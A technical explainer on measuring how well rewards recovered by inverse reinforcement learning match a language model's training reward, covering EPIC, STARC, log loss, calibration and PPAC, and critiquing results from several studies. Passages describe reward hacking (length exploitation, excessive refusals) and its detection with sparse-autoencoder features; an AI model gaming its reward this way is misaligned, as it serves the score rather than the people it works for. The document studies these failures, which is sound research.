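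| works as a filter with one fixed cut-off for all prompts | Threshold accuracy or F1, with the class balance stated | Yes | Yes |
| ranks good outputs near the top for each prompt | Partial AUROC, calculated within prompts | No | No |

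## What a correct ranking leaves unknown

A recovered reward can put every output in the right order and still be badly wrong about the gaps between them. Suppose someone asks a model a factual question, and the model can answer wrongly, say that it doesn't know, or answer correctly:

| Output | r* | r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 9 |
| Right answer | 10 | 10 |

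r̂ orders all three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 1.00. But suppose the model can think of only one answer, which has an even chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 5 points on average under either reward. Saying "I don't know" earns 1 under r*, so the model does better to guess. It earns 9 under r̂, so the model does better to admit ignorance. The best choice differs between the two rewards whenever the chance of being right is between 10% and 90%. If the columns were swapped, the error would encourage a model to guess with only a 15% chance of being right, when r* favours guessing only above 90%.

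The gaps between rewards also affect RLHF, because the penalty for drifting from the starting policy leaves some probability on every output. Suppose the three outputs start with equal probability and β is 5. The earlier formula for the optimal policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.77 when we train with r*, and the average reference reward is 7.8. When we train with r̂, the right answer gets 0.51 and "I don't know" gets 0.42, and the average reference reward is 5.5.

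The sizes of reward differences also matter when choosing between two models. Suppose a new model fixes a factual error on one prompt but writes slightly worse prose on another. Each model wins one comparison, so choosing between them requires knowing how much better each winning response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that relies only on such comparisons can systematically find the model people like best. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for responses, which measure the strength of each preference. Models fine-tuned with these judgments did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models fine-tuned on comparisons alone.

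### What comparisons cannot detect

Earlier sections explained that comparisons may leave a constant for each prompt and the overall scale undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full list of what may be left undetermined in tasks with several steps. At each step an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The move may be partly random, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

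The table shows which changes to a reward would leave the data exactly the same, even with unlimited data, and whether those changes would alter the optimal policy. It covers comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length.

| Change to the reward | Can error-free comparisons reveal it? | Can Bradley–Terry comparisons reveal it? | Is the optimal policy unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | No | Yes, if the noise level is known | Yes |
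| Stretch rewards unevenly, keeping their order and keeping zero at zero | Not in every environment | Yes | Not always |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state (potential shaping) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shift reward between the possible results of an action, keeping its average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the reward for moves that cannot happen | No | No | Yes |

Potential shaping is harmless because the terms it adds largely cancel along any path, leaving an amount that depends on where the agent started. People who compare only complete attempts can't detect shaping whose potential Φ is the same at every starting state.

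The uneven stretch causes the problem in the factual-question example. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing the order is not enough when outcomes are random.

People's mistakes can reveal the sizes of reward differences as well as their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, r* implies that 73% of people choose "I don't know" over the wrong answer, while r̂ implies 99.99%, so enough votes would distinguish the two functions. If people always chose the output with the higher reward, their choices would be identical under both. But this method works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the same pairs receive many votes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not reveal the sizes.

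A reward can also support the right behaviour in one environment and fail in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for A and 10 for B average 5, and so do 10 for A and 0 for B, so demonstrations of good behaviour can't distinguish them. If A becomes 90% likely, the averages become 1 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data leave this ambiguity, the average rewards can take any values wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones.

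When tasks vary in length, even adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior is best. If every step earns 2 points more, comparisons between stretches of equal length don't change, but an agent that lost 1 point per step and should have finished quickly now gains 1 point per step and should never finish. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, reduce this problem by adding steps with zero reward after a task ends, which gives the comparisons a fixed reference level. Chat models mostly avoid the problem because developers treat each reply as a complete task, a choice that Knox and colleagues call unexplained for multi-turn conversations.

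### EPIC

If r* is available as numbers, an evaluator can compare sizes after removing the differences that don't affect behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* does this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. The calculation first canonicalises each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

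C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from distributions the evaluator chooses. If shaping lowers every reward from state s by Φ(s), the average of R(s, A, S′) falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms remove the effect of Φ(s′) and any overall constant.

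The evaluator then samples many transitions and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores scale, and the distance is

EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. For single answers with no later steps, canonicalising a reward function means subtracting each prompt's average reward. In the factual-question example, the correlation ρ is 0.65, which gives a distance of 0.42.

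A small distance limits policy regret, the reference reward lost by optimising r̂ instead of r*:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖r*‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r*‖₂ measures the overall size of r*, and K is large if the optimal policies often make moves that are rare in the evaluator's sample. The bound is loose. With the three outputs sampled equally often, K is 3 and the bound exceeds 100 points, although the largest possible loss is 10. The bound is informative mainly when the distance is close to zero.

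EPIC can still detect differences that training a policy would miss. In a small grid world, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If moves can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid a large penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but an evaluator who trained a policy in the version without slipping might conclude that the rewards were the same.

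The result depends on which transitions the evaluator samples, just as pairwise accuracy depends on the test pairs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tests several rewards in a maze. One of them, Mirage, matches the true reward except near a false goal that agents rarely visit.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, expert moves | EPIC distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
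|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned by AIRL | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The distances predict the returns well except for Mirage, which looks almost perfect when tested on only random or only expert moves. Its flaw shows up on a mixture of the two, because the agent sometimes gets around the wall, as an expert would, and then wanders away from the true goal.

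Canonicalising also requires evaluating r̂ on combinations of states that may never occur together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such inputs, which are far from its training data, and proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EPIC's bound for comparing the loss with the overall size of r*. That size can be enormous even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward, so a loss that is small relative to it may still be most of the difference between those policies. *STARC* also proves that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above zero.

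Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. Each has three steps:

1. Canonicalise the rewards, removing both potential shaping and shifts between the possible results of an action.
2. Normalise each reward by dividing it by a measure of its size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to canonicalise is to choose any fixed policy, let V(s) be the average discounted reward it earns from state s onwards, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′.

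Let J*(π) be the average total reward of policy π under r*, and Ĵ(π) the same under r̂. In a given environment with finitely many states and actions, there is a constant U such that whenever Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U × (best J* − worst J*) × d(r*, r̂)

This limits the loss from any policy change that r̂ scores as an improvement or as neutral, including changes that stop well short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for another constant L, some such change loses at least L × (best J* − worst J*) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The theorems don't give universal values for U and L, so a distance of 0.2 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of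 lost reward.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same kind of normalisation. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised the correlation for STARC to 0.873.

Larger environments are harder because the evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm. A reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the test rewards sensibly, but noise inflated them because errors in either direction add to a sum of absolute values.

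### The one-step calculation

Most of this difficulty disappears for single answers, because canonicalising requires only an average. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version for language models. It centres each set of scores, divides them by the sum of their absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets. In the example, r* has a mean of 3.67 and r̂ has a mean of 6.33.

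| Output | r*, centred | r̂, centred | r*, normalised | r̂, normalised | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −3.67 | −6.33 | −0.29 | −0.50 | 0.21 |
| "I don't know" | −2.67 | 2.67 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Right answer | 6.33 | 3.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The absolute values add up to 12.67 for both rewards, and the distance is 0.84. This distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, so 0.84 is a large error for a reward with perfect pairwise accuracy.

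The worst-case loss is large too. A policy that answers correctly 90% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time averages 9 under r̂, and so does a policy that always says "I don't know". Someone who relied on r̂ would be indifferent between them, but switching from the first to the second would cut the average reference reward from 9 to 1. This loss of 8 points, out of a possible 10, is the largest that can result from a switch that doesn't lower the average under r̂.

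With several prompts, the evaluator should centre the scores separately for each prompt. Patel and colleagues' formula subtracts one average from all the scores, which leaves in any constants that differ between prompts. In the earlier table of Moon and France answers, the shifted reward predicts the same choices as r*, yet its distance from r* is 0.97 with a single average and 0 with an average for each prompt. A properly computed distance can still disagree with a ranking score, and in one of Patel and colleagues' comparisons the method with the highest AUROC did not have the smallest distance.

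The main drawback of EPIC and STARC is that both need numerical values of r*, which human comparisons don't supply. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* acknowledges that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. It suggests fitting a stand-in to a large dataset and using the triangle inequality. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of r* and r̂ is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then r̂ is within 0.15 of r*, but someone still has to establish that the stand-in is within 0.05 of r*.

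### Log loss and calibration

When only comparisons are available, the Bradley–Terry model provides another way to test the sizes of reward differences, because it turns each difference, or margin, into a predicted probability. Log loss measures how well these probabilities fit held-out pairs by averaging −log σ(margin), the same loss that training minimises.

Suppose people compare each pair of the three outputs equally often and choose according to r*. Both r* and r̂ would match 91% of their choices, but the expected log loss is 0.19 for r* and 0.91 for r̂. A reward function that ranks every output correctly can therefore have a worse log loss than predicting 50% for every pair, which would give 0.69. Most of r̂'s loss comes from comparisons between the wrong answer and "I don't know", where people choose the wrong answer 27% of the time but r̂ gives that choice a probability near zero.

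Log loss also penalises a reward that has the right proportions but the wrong scale. The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying all the margins by a single number, chosen on separate data. In the example, the best multiplier lowers the loss of r̂ from 0.91 to 0.45. This is still more than twice the loss of r*, because rescaling does not correct the relative spacing of the rewards.

A reward function is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each output. Among pairs where it gives the favoured output an 80% probability, people should choose that output 80% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures this with expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of choices in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *RewardUQ* enters every pair in both orders so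 the result doesn't depend on which output came first. In the example, with the 73% prediction in one bin and the two near-certain ones in another, r̂ has an error of 0.18.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A reward function that gives every output the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if each pair is counted in both orders. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Log loss is the better single check because it penalises both uninformative predictions and misplaced confidence.

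Both checks require scores that represent choice probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 and left out two models trained by quantile regression, because their scores don't have that meaning. Most labels in that benchmark record which answer is correct, so a calibrated 80% there is the chance that an answer is correct, not the share of people who prefer it.

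The labels also have to be trustworthy. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a language model standing in for human judges can be calibrated to a human population and still pull the fitted reward away from what those people want. For example, suppose a judge gives the better answer a probability of 70% on a set of pairs, while people choose it 60% of the time when it is the longer answer and 80% when it is the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, the judge is calibrated on average, but a reward fitted to its labels will overvalue length.

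### Ranking policies instead of outputs

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a test that needs neither reference scores nor a policy trained on r̂. The policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of attempts at a task and assumes that the preferred attempts come from an expert who is optimal under r*. The method has four steps:

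1. Estimate from the preferred attempts how valuable each action is to the expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected attempts.
3. Improve that policy repeatedly by raising the probability of actions that are valuable to the expert, saving some of the policies along the way. If the value estimates are exact, each policy is better than the last under r*.
4. Run each saved policy, average its reward under r̂, and calculate the rank correlation between this order and the known one.

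A PPAC of 1 means r̂ ranks the policies correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order. Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with TAC, a pairwise measure, and with an estimated STARC distance on ten versions of a task in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Reward | TAC | PPAC | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
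| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.73 |
| Constant reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.60 |

TAC gives a perfect score to every reward except the constant one. PPAC separates the two flawed rewards from the sound ones. The estimated distance to the true reward is smaller for the useless constant reward than for either reward with a bonus, which is further evidence that sampled STARC distances can mislead in tasks with many steps.

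PPAC assumes examples from an optimal expert, which people don't provide when they choose the better of two mediocre answers, and its guarantee of steady improvement fails if the value estimates are poor. Wang and colleagues also say that a high score is evidence for r̂ only on behaviour like that in the data.

For single answers with exact values, each round of improvement multiplies an output's probability by a factor that increases with r*. This raises the average of any reward that ranks outputs in the same order as r*. In the factual-question example, with equal starting probabilities and the same update strength as before, one round raises the average from 3.7 to 7.8 under r* and from 6.3 to 8.8 under r̂. PPAC is therefore 1 for this r̂, so it can't detect the error that the one-step STARC distance reveals.

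### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward don't depend on the gaps between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that finding the best response requires a reward only up to a monotonic transformation, which is any change that preserves order. In best-of-n selection, the user samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Both rewards in the example select the right answer whenever it is among the samples, and "I don't know" whenever the only alternative is a wrong answer. On this view, developers can reasonably use methods that improve accuracy without producing calibrated probabilities.

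The argument is sound for selection among known outputs. It does not extend to choices that average over outcomes, such as whether to guess, or to RLHF with a penalty, where the gaps determine how far each probability moves. (They also determine the reward variance, which can affect how fast a policy learns.)

It also assumes that the order is right. As in the earlier example with five outputs, the loss from an error depends on where it is in the ranking. If all three outputs are available, swapping the lower two loses no points, while swapping the top two loses 9 of the 10.

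## What reward-recovery experiments on language models found

Three groups trained language models against known rewards, then tried to recover those rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues and Patel and colleagues used toxicity classifiers and small language models, while Beigi and colleagues used five general-purpose reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. All three report high scores, but they compared r̂ with different things, and only some of the scores measure preference fidelity.

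### Agreement with people and agreement with r*

Joselowitz and colleagues' main experiment uses two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. It has four steps:

1. Train each model by reinforcement learning, with the sign-reversed output of a toxicity classifier as r* and a penalty for drifting.
2. Pair non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the model before training.
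3. Fit r̂ by max-margin IRL, which requires the preferred text to outscore the rejected text by a set margin. Only a single linear layer on top of the frozen language model learns anything.
4. Test r̂ on 500 sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Half of the 500 are toxic.

The reported threshold accuracy, the share of single texts on the correct side of a cut-off, is 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. The F1 scores are 82.36% and 86.19%, respectively. Joselowitz and colleagues also report that both recovered rewards slightly outperform r*, the toxicity classifier. This is possible because the test measures agreement with people rather than with r*. The classifier makes mistakes by that standard, and a perfect copy of it would make the same ones.

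An appendix gives enough detail to work out how often r̂ agrees with r* for the 410M model. There, r̂ classifies 95.2% of toxic and 74.0% of non-toxic test sentences correctly, or 84.6% overall. r̂ and r* classify 72.0% of sentences the same way. r̂ is right and r* is wrong on another 14.6%, so r* must be right and r̂ wrong on the remaining 13.4%.

| | r* right | r* wrong |
|---|---|---|
| r̂ right | 70.0% | 14.6% |
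| r̂ wrong | 13.4% | 2.0% |

Measured against people's labels, r* has an accuracy of 83.4% and r̂ has 84.6%. Two classifiers this accurate, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 73% of sentences. r̂ and r* agree on 72.0%, which is no evidence that r̂ learned anything specific to r* beyond responding to toxicity, and those specifics are what an auditor wants to find. One r̂ from a failed training run classified every sentence as non-toxic and still agreed with r* on 64.2% of them.

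The appendix figures also imply lower accuracies than the headline ones. For the 70M model, r̂ is right on 99.2% of non-toxic and 50% of toxic sentences, an average of 74.6%. The choice of cut-off could explain most of this gap. Non-toxic sentences average 11.06 and toxic ones 1.07, with standard deviations of 5.78 and 4.89, so many toxic sentences score above a cut-off of zero. If the scores in each group are roughly normal, moving the cut-off to about 5.6 raises accuracy to about 83%. The fitting loss depends only on differences between scores, so it can't determine where zero should be. Under the same normality assumption, pooled AUROC would be about 0.91 for the 70M model and 0.97 for the 410M one. The recovered rewards may therefore order toxic and non-toxic comments better than the accuracies suggest.

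It is less clear how much r̂ learned from the trained model. The method calls for pairs of model outputs, but Joselowitz and colleagues describe drawing each training batch from a pool of 1,500 Jigsaw sentences, half of them toxic. If human labels determined which sentences were preferred, r̂ could have learned to recognise toxicity without any information from the trained model. But accuracy for the 70M model dropped to 50% when its reinforcement learning had failed, which suggests the model's outputs did matter.

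In their smaller experiment, with sentences that end in an adjective, r̂ had a recall of 0.90 (the share of positive examples it found), a precision of 0.75 (the share of its positive classifications that were right) and a Kendall's tau of only 0.40 on 500 sentences. The tau may be better than it looks. r* was +0.5 for an inoffensive adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. About half of all pairs contain two sentences of the same kind, and only noise determines their order. Even an r̂ that separated the two kinds perfectly would therefore have a tau of about 0.50, and 0.40 would mean that r̂ ordered about 90% of the toxic–inoffensive pairs correctly. If Joselowitz and colleagues instead calculated tau-b from the plain labels, the conversion given earlier yields 78%.

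### Eight rewards with similar F1 scores

Joselowitz and colleagues fitted r̂ for the 70M model over 60 epochs and kept the reward function from each one. Eight of these reward functions had an F1 above 0.80 but assigned quite different scores. Some gave toxic sentences large negative scores, and others gave non-toxic sentences large positive ones.

Joselowitz and colleagues call this variety a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. That interpretation is hard to accept, because the eight rewards are snapshots of one fitting run and human preferences did not change between epochs. Some of the variety may also be harmless. A reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text differs from one of 0 and −10 only by a constant, so both would train the same policy.

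Other differences do matter, and F1 cannot detect them. Joselowitz and colleagues reworded some comments and recorded the scores before and after:

| Change to the comment | r* | r̂ (70M) | r̂ (410M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a polite notice about deleting an article | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
| Remove the insult from a complaint | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |

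The paraphrase hardly changed r* but cut both recovered rewards by more than half. Removing the insult raised r* by 2.85 but raised the 70M model's r̂ by only 0.02. All the polite versions still score above zero for the 70M model, so a classifier with its cut-off at zero would put them all in the same class. But a policy trained on that r̂ would gain far more reward from imitating the original notice's wording than from dropping the insult. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

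### When AUROC and STARC disagree

Patel and colleagues tried to narrow down the possible rewards by focusing on the pairs that r̂ gets wrong or nearly wrong. They trained several models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, again with a classifier as r*. For each model, they generated 20,000 source-labelled pairs, in which the trained model's output counts as preferred.

Failure-aware IRL makes r̂ the sum of two parts. One is fitted to every pair, and the other is a correction fitted only to "failures". A pair can count as a failure because its margin is small or negative, a test that needs no labels beyond each output's source. If toxicity labels are available, a pair can instead count as a failure because r̂ gives one of its outputs a reward with the wrong sign. The correction uses a stricter loss, which requires a wider margin or a more confident prediction, and the correction's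 weight shrinks during fitting. In the version without toxicity labels, the share of pairs treated as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds.

Patel and colleagues combined both definitions of failure with two basic losses, max-margin and max-entropy. The second is the Bradley–Terry loss with an adjustable scale. These are the results for Pythia-410M:

| Method | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
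|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, standard | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Max-entropy, standard | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Max-entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin, failures from margins | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
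| Max-entropy, failures from margins | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The max-entropy method with failures from margins has the best F1 and the best AUROC, 0.922. But its STARC distance, which compares the sizes of reward differences and should be low, is 0.822, worse than the 0.686 and 0.709 of the two standard methods. In the table by Patel and colleagues, a variant that uses toxicity labels has the lowest distance, 11% below that of the matching standard method. They write, however, that the variant without labels has the lowest distance and reduces the error by up to 24%. The only 24% change in the table between a variant and its matching standard method is an increase, from 0.686 to 0.850. The distances for all four failure-aware variants also vary more between random seeds than those for the standard methods, although Patel and colleagues report less variation.

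The disagreement between the two measures need not be a mistake. Demanding wider margins can repair the order while spoiling the spacing, as in this invented example with four outputs:

| Output | Label | r* | r̂, standard | r̂, wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | non-toxic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | non-toxic | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| C | toxic | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| D | toxic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard r̂ swaps B and C, which are almost equal under r*. Its AUROC is 0.75 and its distance from r* is 0.18. The other r̂ separates the two groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 10 and its distance is 0.82.

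The variants that choose failures by margin have larger distances than those that use labels, possibly because a small margin can be correct as well as an error. Two harmless outputs, for example, can deserve nearly equal rewards. Patel and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they varied the mix of pairs. When few pairs set a toxic output against a non-toxic one, the failure-aware method's distance was about the same as the standard methods' or slightly worse. As the share of such pairs rose, its distance improved faster than theirs.

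The same point limits their main theorem, under which stricter requirements on failures shrink the set of rewards consistent with the data. The smaller set may no longer contain r*. If r* gives two outputs the same score, rescaling r* cannot produce a positive margin between them, so requiring such a margin excludes r*.

The measures may also disagree because AUROC compares r̂ with two-valued labels, while STARC compares it with the classifier's numerical scores. Patel and colleagues define the STARC distance in two ways and don't state which one the table uses. The main text uses the one-step calculation explained in the previous section, while an appendix uses the average squared error left after fitting r* to r̂ with the best scale and constant. Doubling every score in r̂ leaves the first unchanged and quadruples the second, so the second would penalise any method that produces wider margins.

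The table's test set is also uncertain. Its caption refers to preference pairs from Pythia-410M, but the description of the experiment specifies a held-out test on 2,000 human-labelled Jigsaw comments. The F1 scores fit the comments better, because they are close to the accuracies from a separate count on 10,000 Jigsaw comments. The standard max-entropy method had an F1 score of 0.760 and classified 77.0% of those comments correctly, while its counterpart with failures from margins had an F1 score of 0.802 and classified 82.5% correctly. If the table does use comments, its AUROC is pooled over texts that don't share a prompt.

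The failure-aware reward clearly classified those 10,000 comments better than the standard one. It alone was right on 1,001 of them, and the standard reward alone was right on 457. The paired calculation from earlier gives an accuracy difference of 5.4 percentage points, with an interval of about ±0.7.

### Testing the recovered reward against r*

Beigi and colleagues tested preference fidelity more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B against each of five existing reward models in turn, so that they could score any output with both r* and r̂. Their fitting method, contrastive IRL, shows r̂ one output from the trained model and four from the original model, all for the same prompt. The loss is low when the trained model's output scores well above the rest:

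L = −log [ exp r̂(x, y⁺) / ( exp r̂(x, y⁺) + Σ exp r̂(x, yⱼ⁻) ) ]

With one original output instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The results for each reference reward were:

| r* | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap of top 10% | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
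| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

Spearman correlation compares the ranks that r̂ and r* give to the same outputs. *IR³* reports in its introduction that the correlation is at least 0.89 in every configuration and that the win rates are within 2 points of 50%. But its table shows correlations as low as 0.81 and a win rate as low as 45.8%.

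Pairwise accuracy of 84% to 88% is the clearest evidence in these studies that IRL can recover how a language model's training reward ranks outputs. The labels come from r* without noise, so the remaining 12% to 16% are errors in r̂. Accuracy rose from 80.2% with 5,000 sets of outputs to 87.8% with 50,000, but only to 88.1% with 100,000. Increasing the number of original outputs from one to four raised accuracy from 85.2% to 87.8%, while sixteen gave only 88.2%. Enlarging the reward network beyond about 100 million parameters didn't help. Beigi and colleagues suggest that accuracy is limited by how much information the two models' outputs contain. This is plausible because the outputs reveal r* fully only if reinforcement learning reached its optimum.

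The overlap figures give the share of outputs in r*'s top tenth that are also in r̂'s top tenth. An overlap of 91% is surprisingly high, since it would be about 70% if the two rewards followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Errors must therefore be rarer near the top than elsewhere, which is encouraging for identifying what r* rewarded most.

Beigi and colleagues don't explain whether the two outputs in a test pair answer the same prompt or come from the same model, which affects all of these figures. If pairs mix prompts, the arbitrary constants could make r̂ look worse than it is. If each pair has one output from each model, recognizing the source could make r̂ look better than it is.

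### AUROC for other tasks

*IR³* also reports AUROC values of 0.86 to 0.91 for a score that detects reward hacking, meaning outputs that earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw. These values do not measure preference fidelity. To compute the score, Beigi and colleagues break down the internal activity of r̂ with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation pattern with a small number of features. They then look for features that add an unusually large amount to the reward on a set of known hacked outputs (about 100 to 500 are enough). The detection score is the combined contribution of those features.

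| Type of hacking | AUROC of the reward being hacked | AUROC of the detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic flaw | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.86 |

This is a separate question because, as the middle column shows, even a perfect copy of the hacked reward would have an AUROC of only about 0.7 on this task. Hacked outputs and good ones can both score highly. Detection works by isolating one part of r̂, and it requires examples of the hack.

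An AUROC can also measure only how well a reward distinguishes texts from different sources. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) fitted rewards to demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children. Each r̂ used eight features of an answer, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out prompts, the rewards separated the demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUROC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

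Wiliński and colleagues then used r̂ to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers to each prompt, and a language model compared that answer with another of the 16. The chosen answer won 62.7% of the decided comparisons for children and 54.1% for adults, though the 95% interval for adults includes 50%. They point out that ranking answers from one model to one prompt is a different task from telling two sources apart. The 16 answers also tended to be alike, which left little room for improvement.

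In the same study, a falling AUROC was a useful warning sign during training. When a policy trained against a fixed r̂, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and AUROC fell to 0.076. That value means r̂ scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, because r̂ had learned to reward length. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting r̂ to the policy's latest answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and AUROC near 0.54. An AUROC close to chance was better here because the policy's answers were supposed to become hard to distinguish from the demonstrations.

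### Retraining a model on the recovered reward

Another way to test r̂ is to train the original model on it and compare the result with the model trained on r*. Joselowitz and colleagues did so with 15 random seeds and measured how often the models produced toxic text in response to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing this:

| Model | Before training | Trained on r* | Trained on r̂ | Trained on r̂ from a failed run |
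|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% | 16.51% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% | 23.60% |

For the 70M model, r̂ reproduced the whole effect of r*. The 410M model is a weaker test because training on r* lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 points, which left little to reproduce. Yet the 410M model's r̂ had the higher threshold accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy depended more on how well the larger model represents toxicity than on how training on r* had changed the model.

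Patel and colleagues retrained SmolLM2-360M and found toxicity rates of about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard IRL reward and 4% with r*. These results could have helped settle whether AUROC or STARC is the better guide, but they don't specify which failure-aware variant they used. If it chose failures by margin, the reward that trained the better policy may have had a worse STARC distance, but if it used toxicity labels, the two measures would have agreed. The published distances are also for a different model, Pythia-410M.

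Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from policies trained on r̂ and on r*. The win rates in the earlier table, 45.8% to 49.2%, are close to an even split. An even split means that the judge found the answers equally good, though, and two policies can be equally good in different ways. A separate comparison of methods gives a fuller picture:

| Policy | Average r* | Win rate | Divergence from the policy trained on r* |
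|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Imitation of the trained model's outputs | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Trained on r̂ | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| Direct preference optimization | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Trained on r* | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

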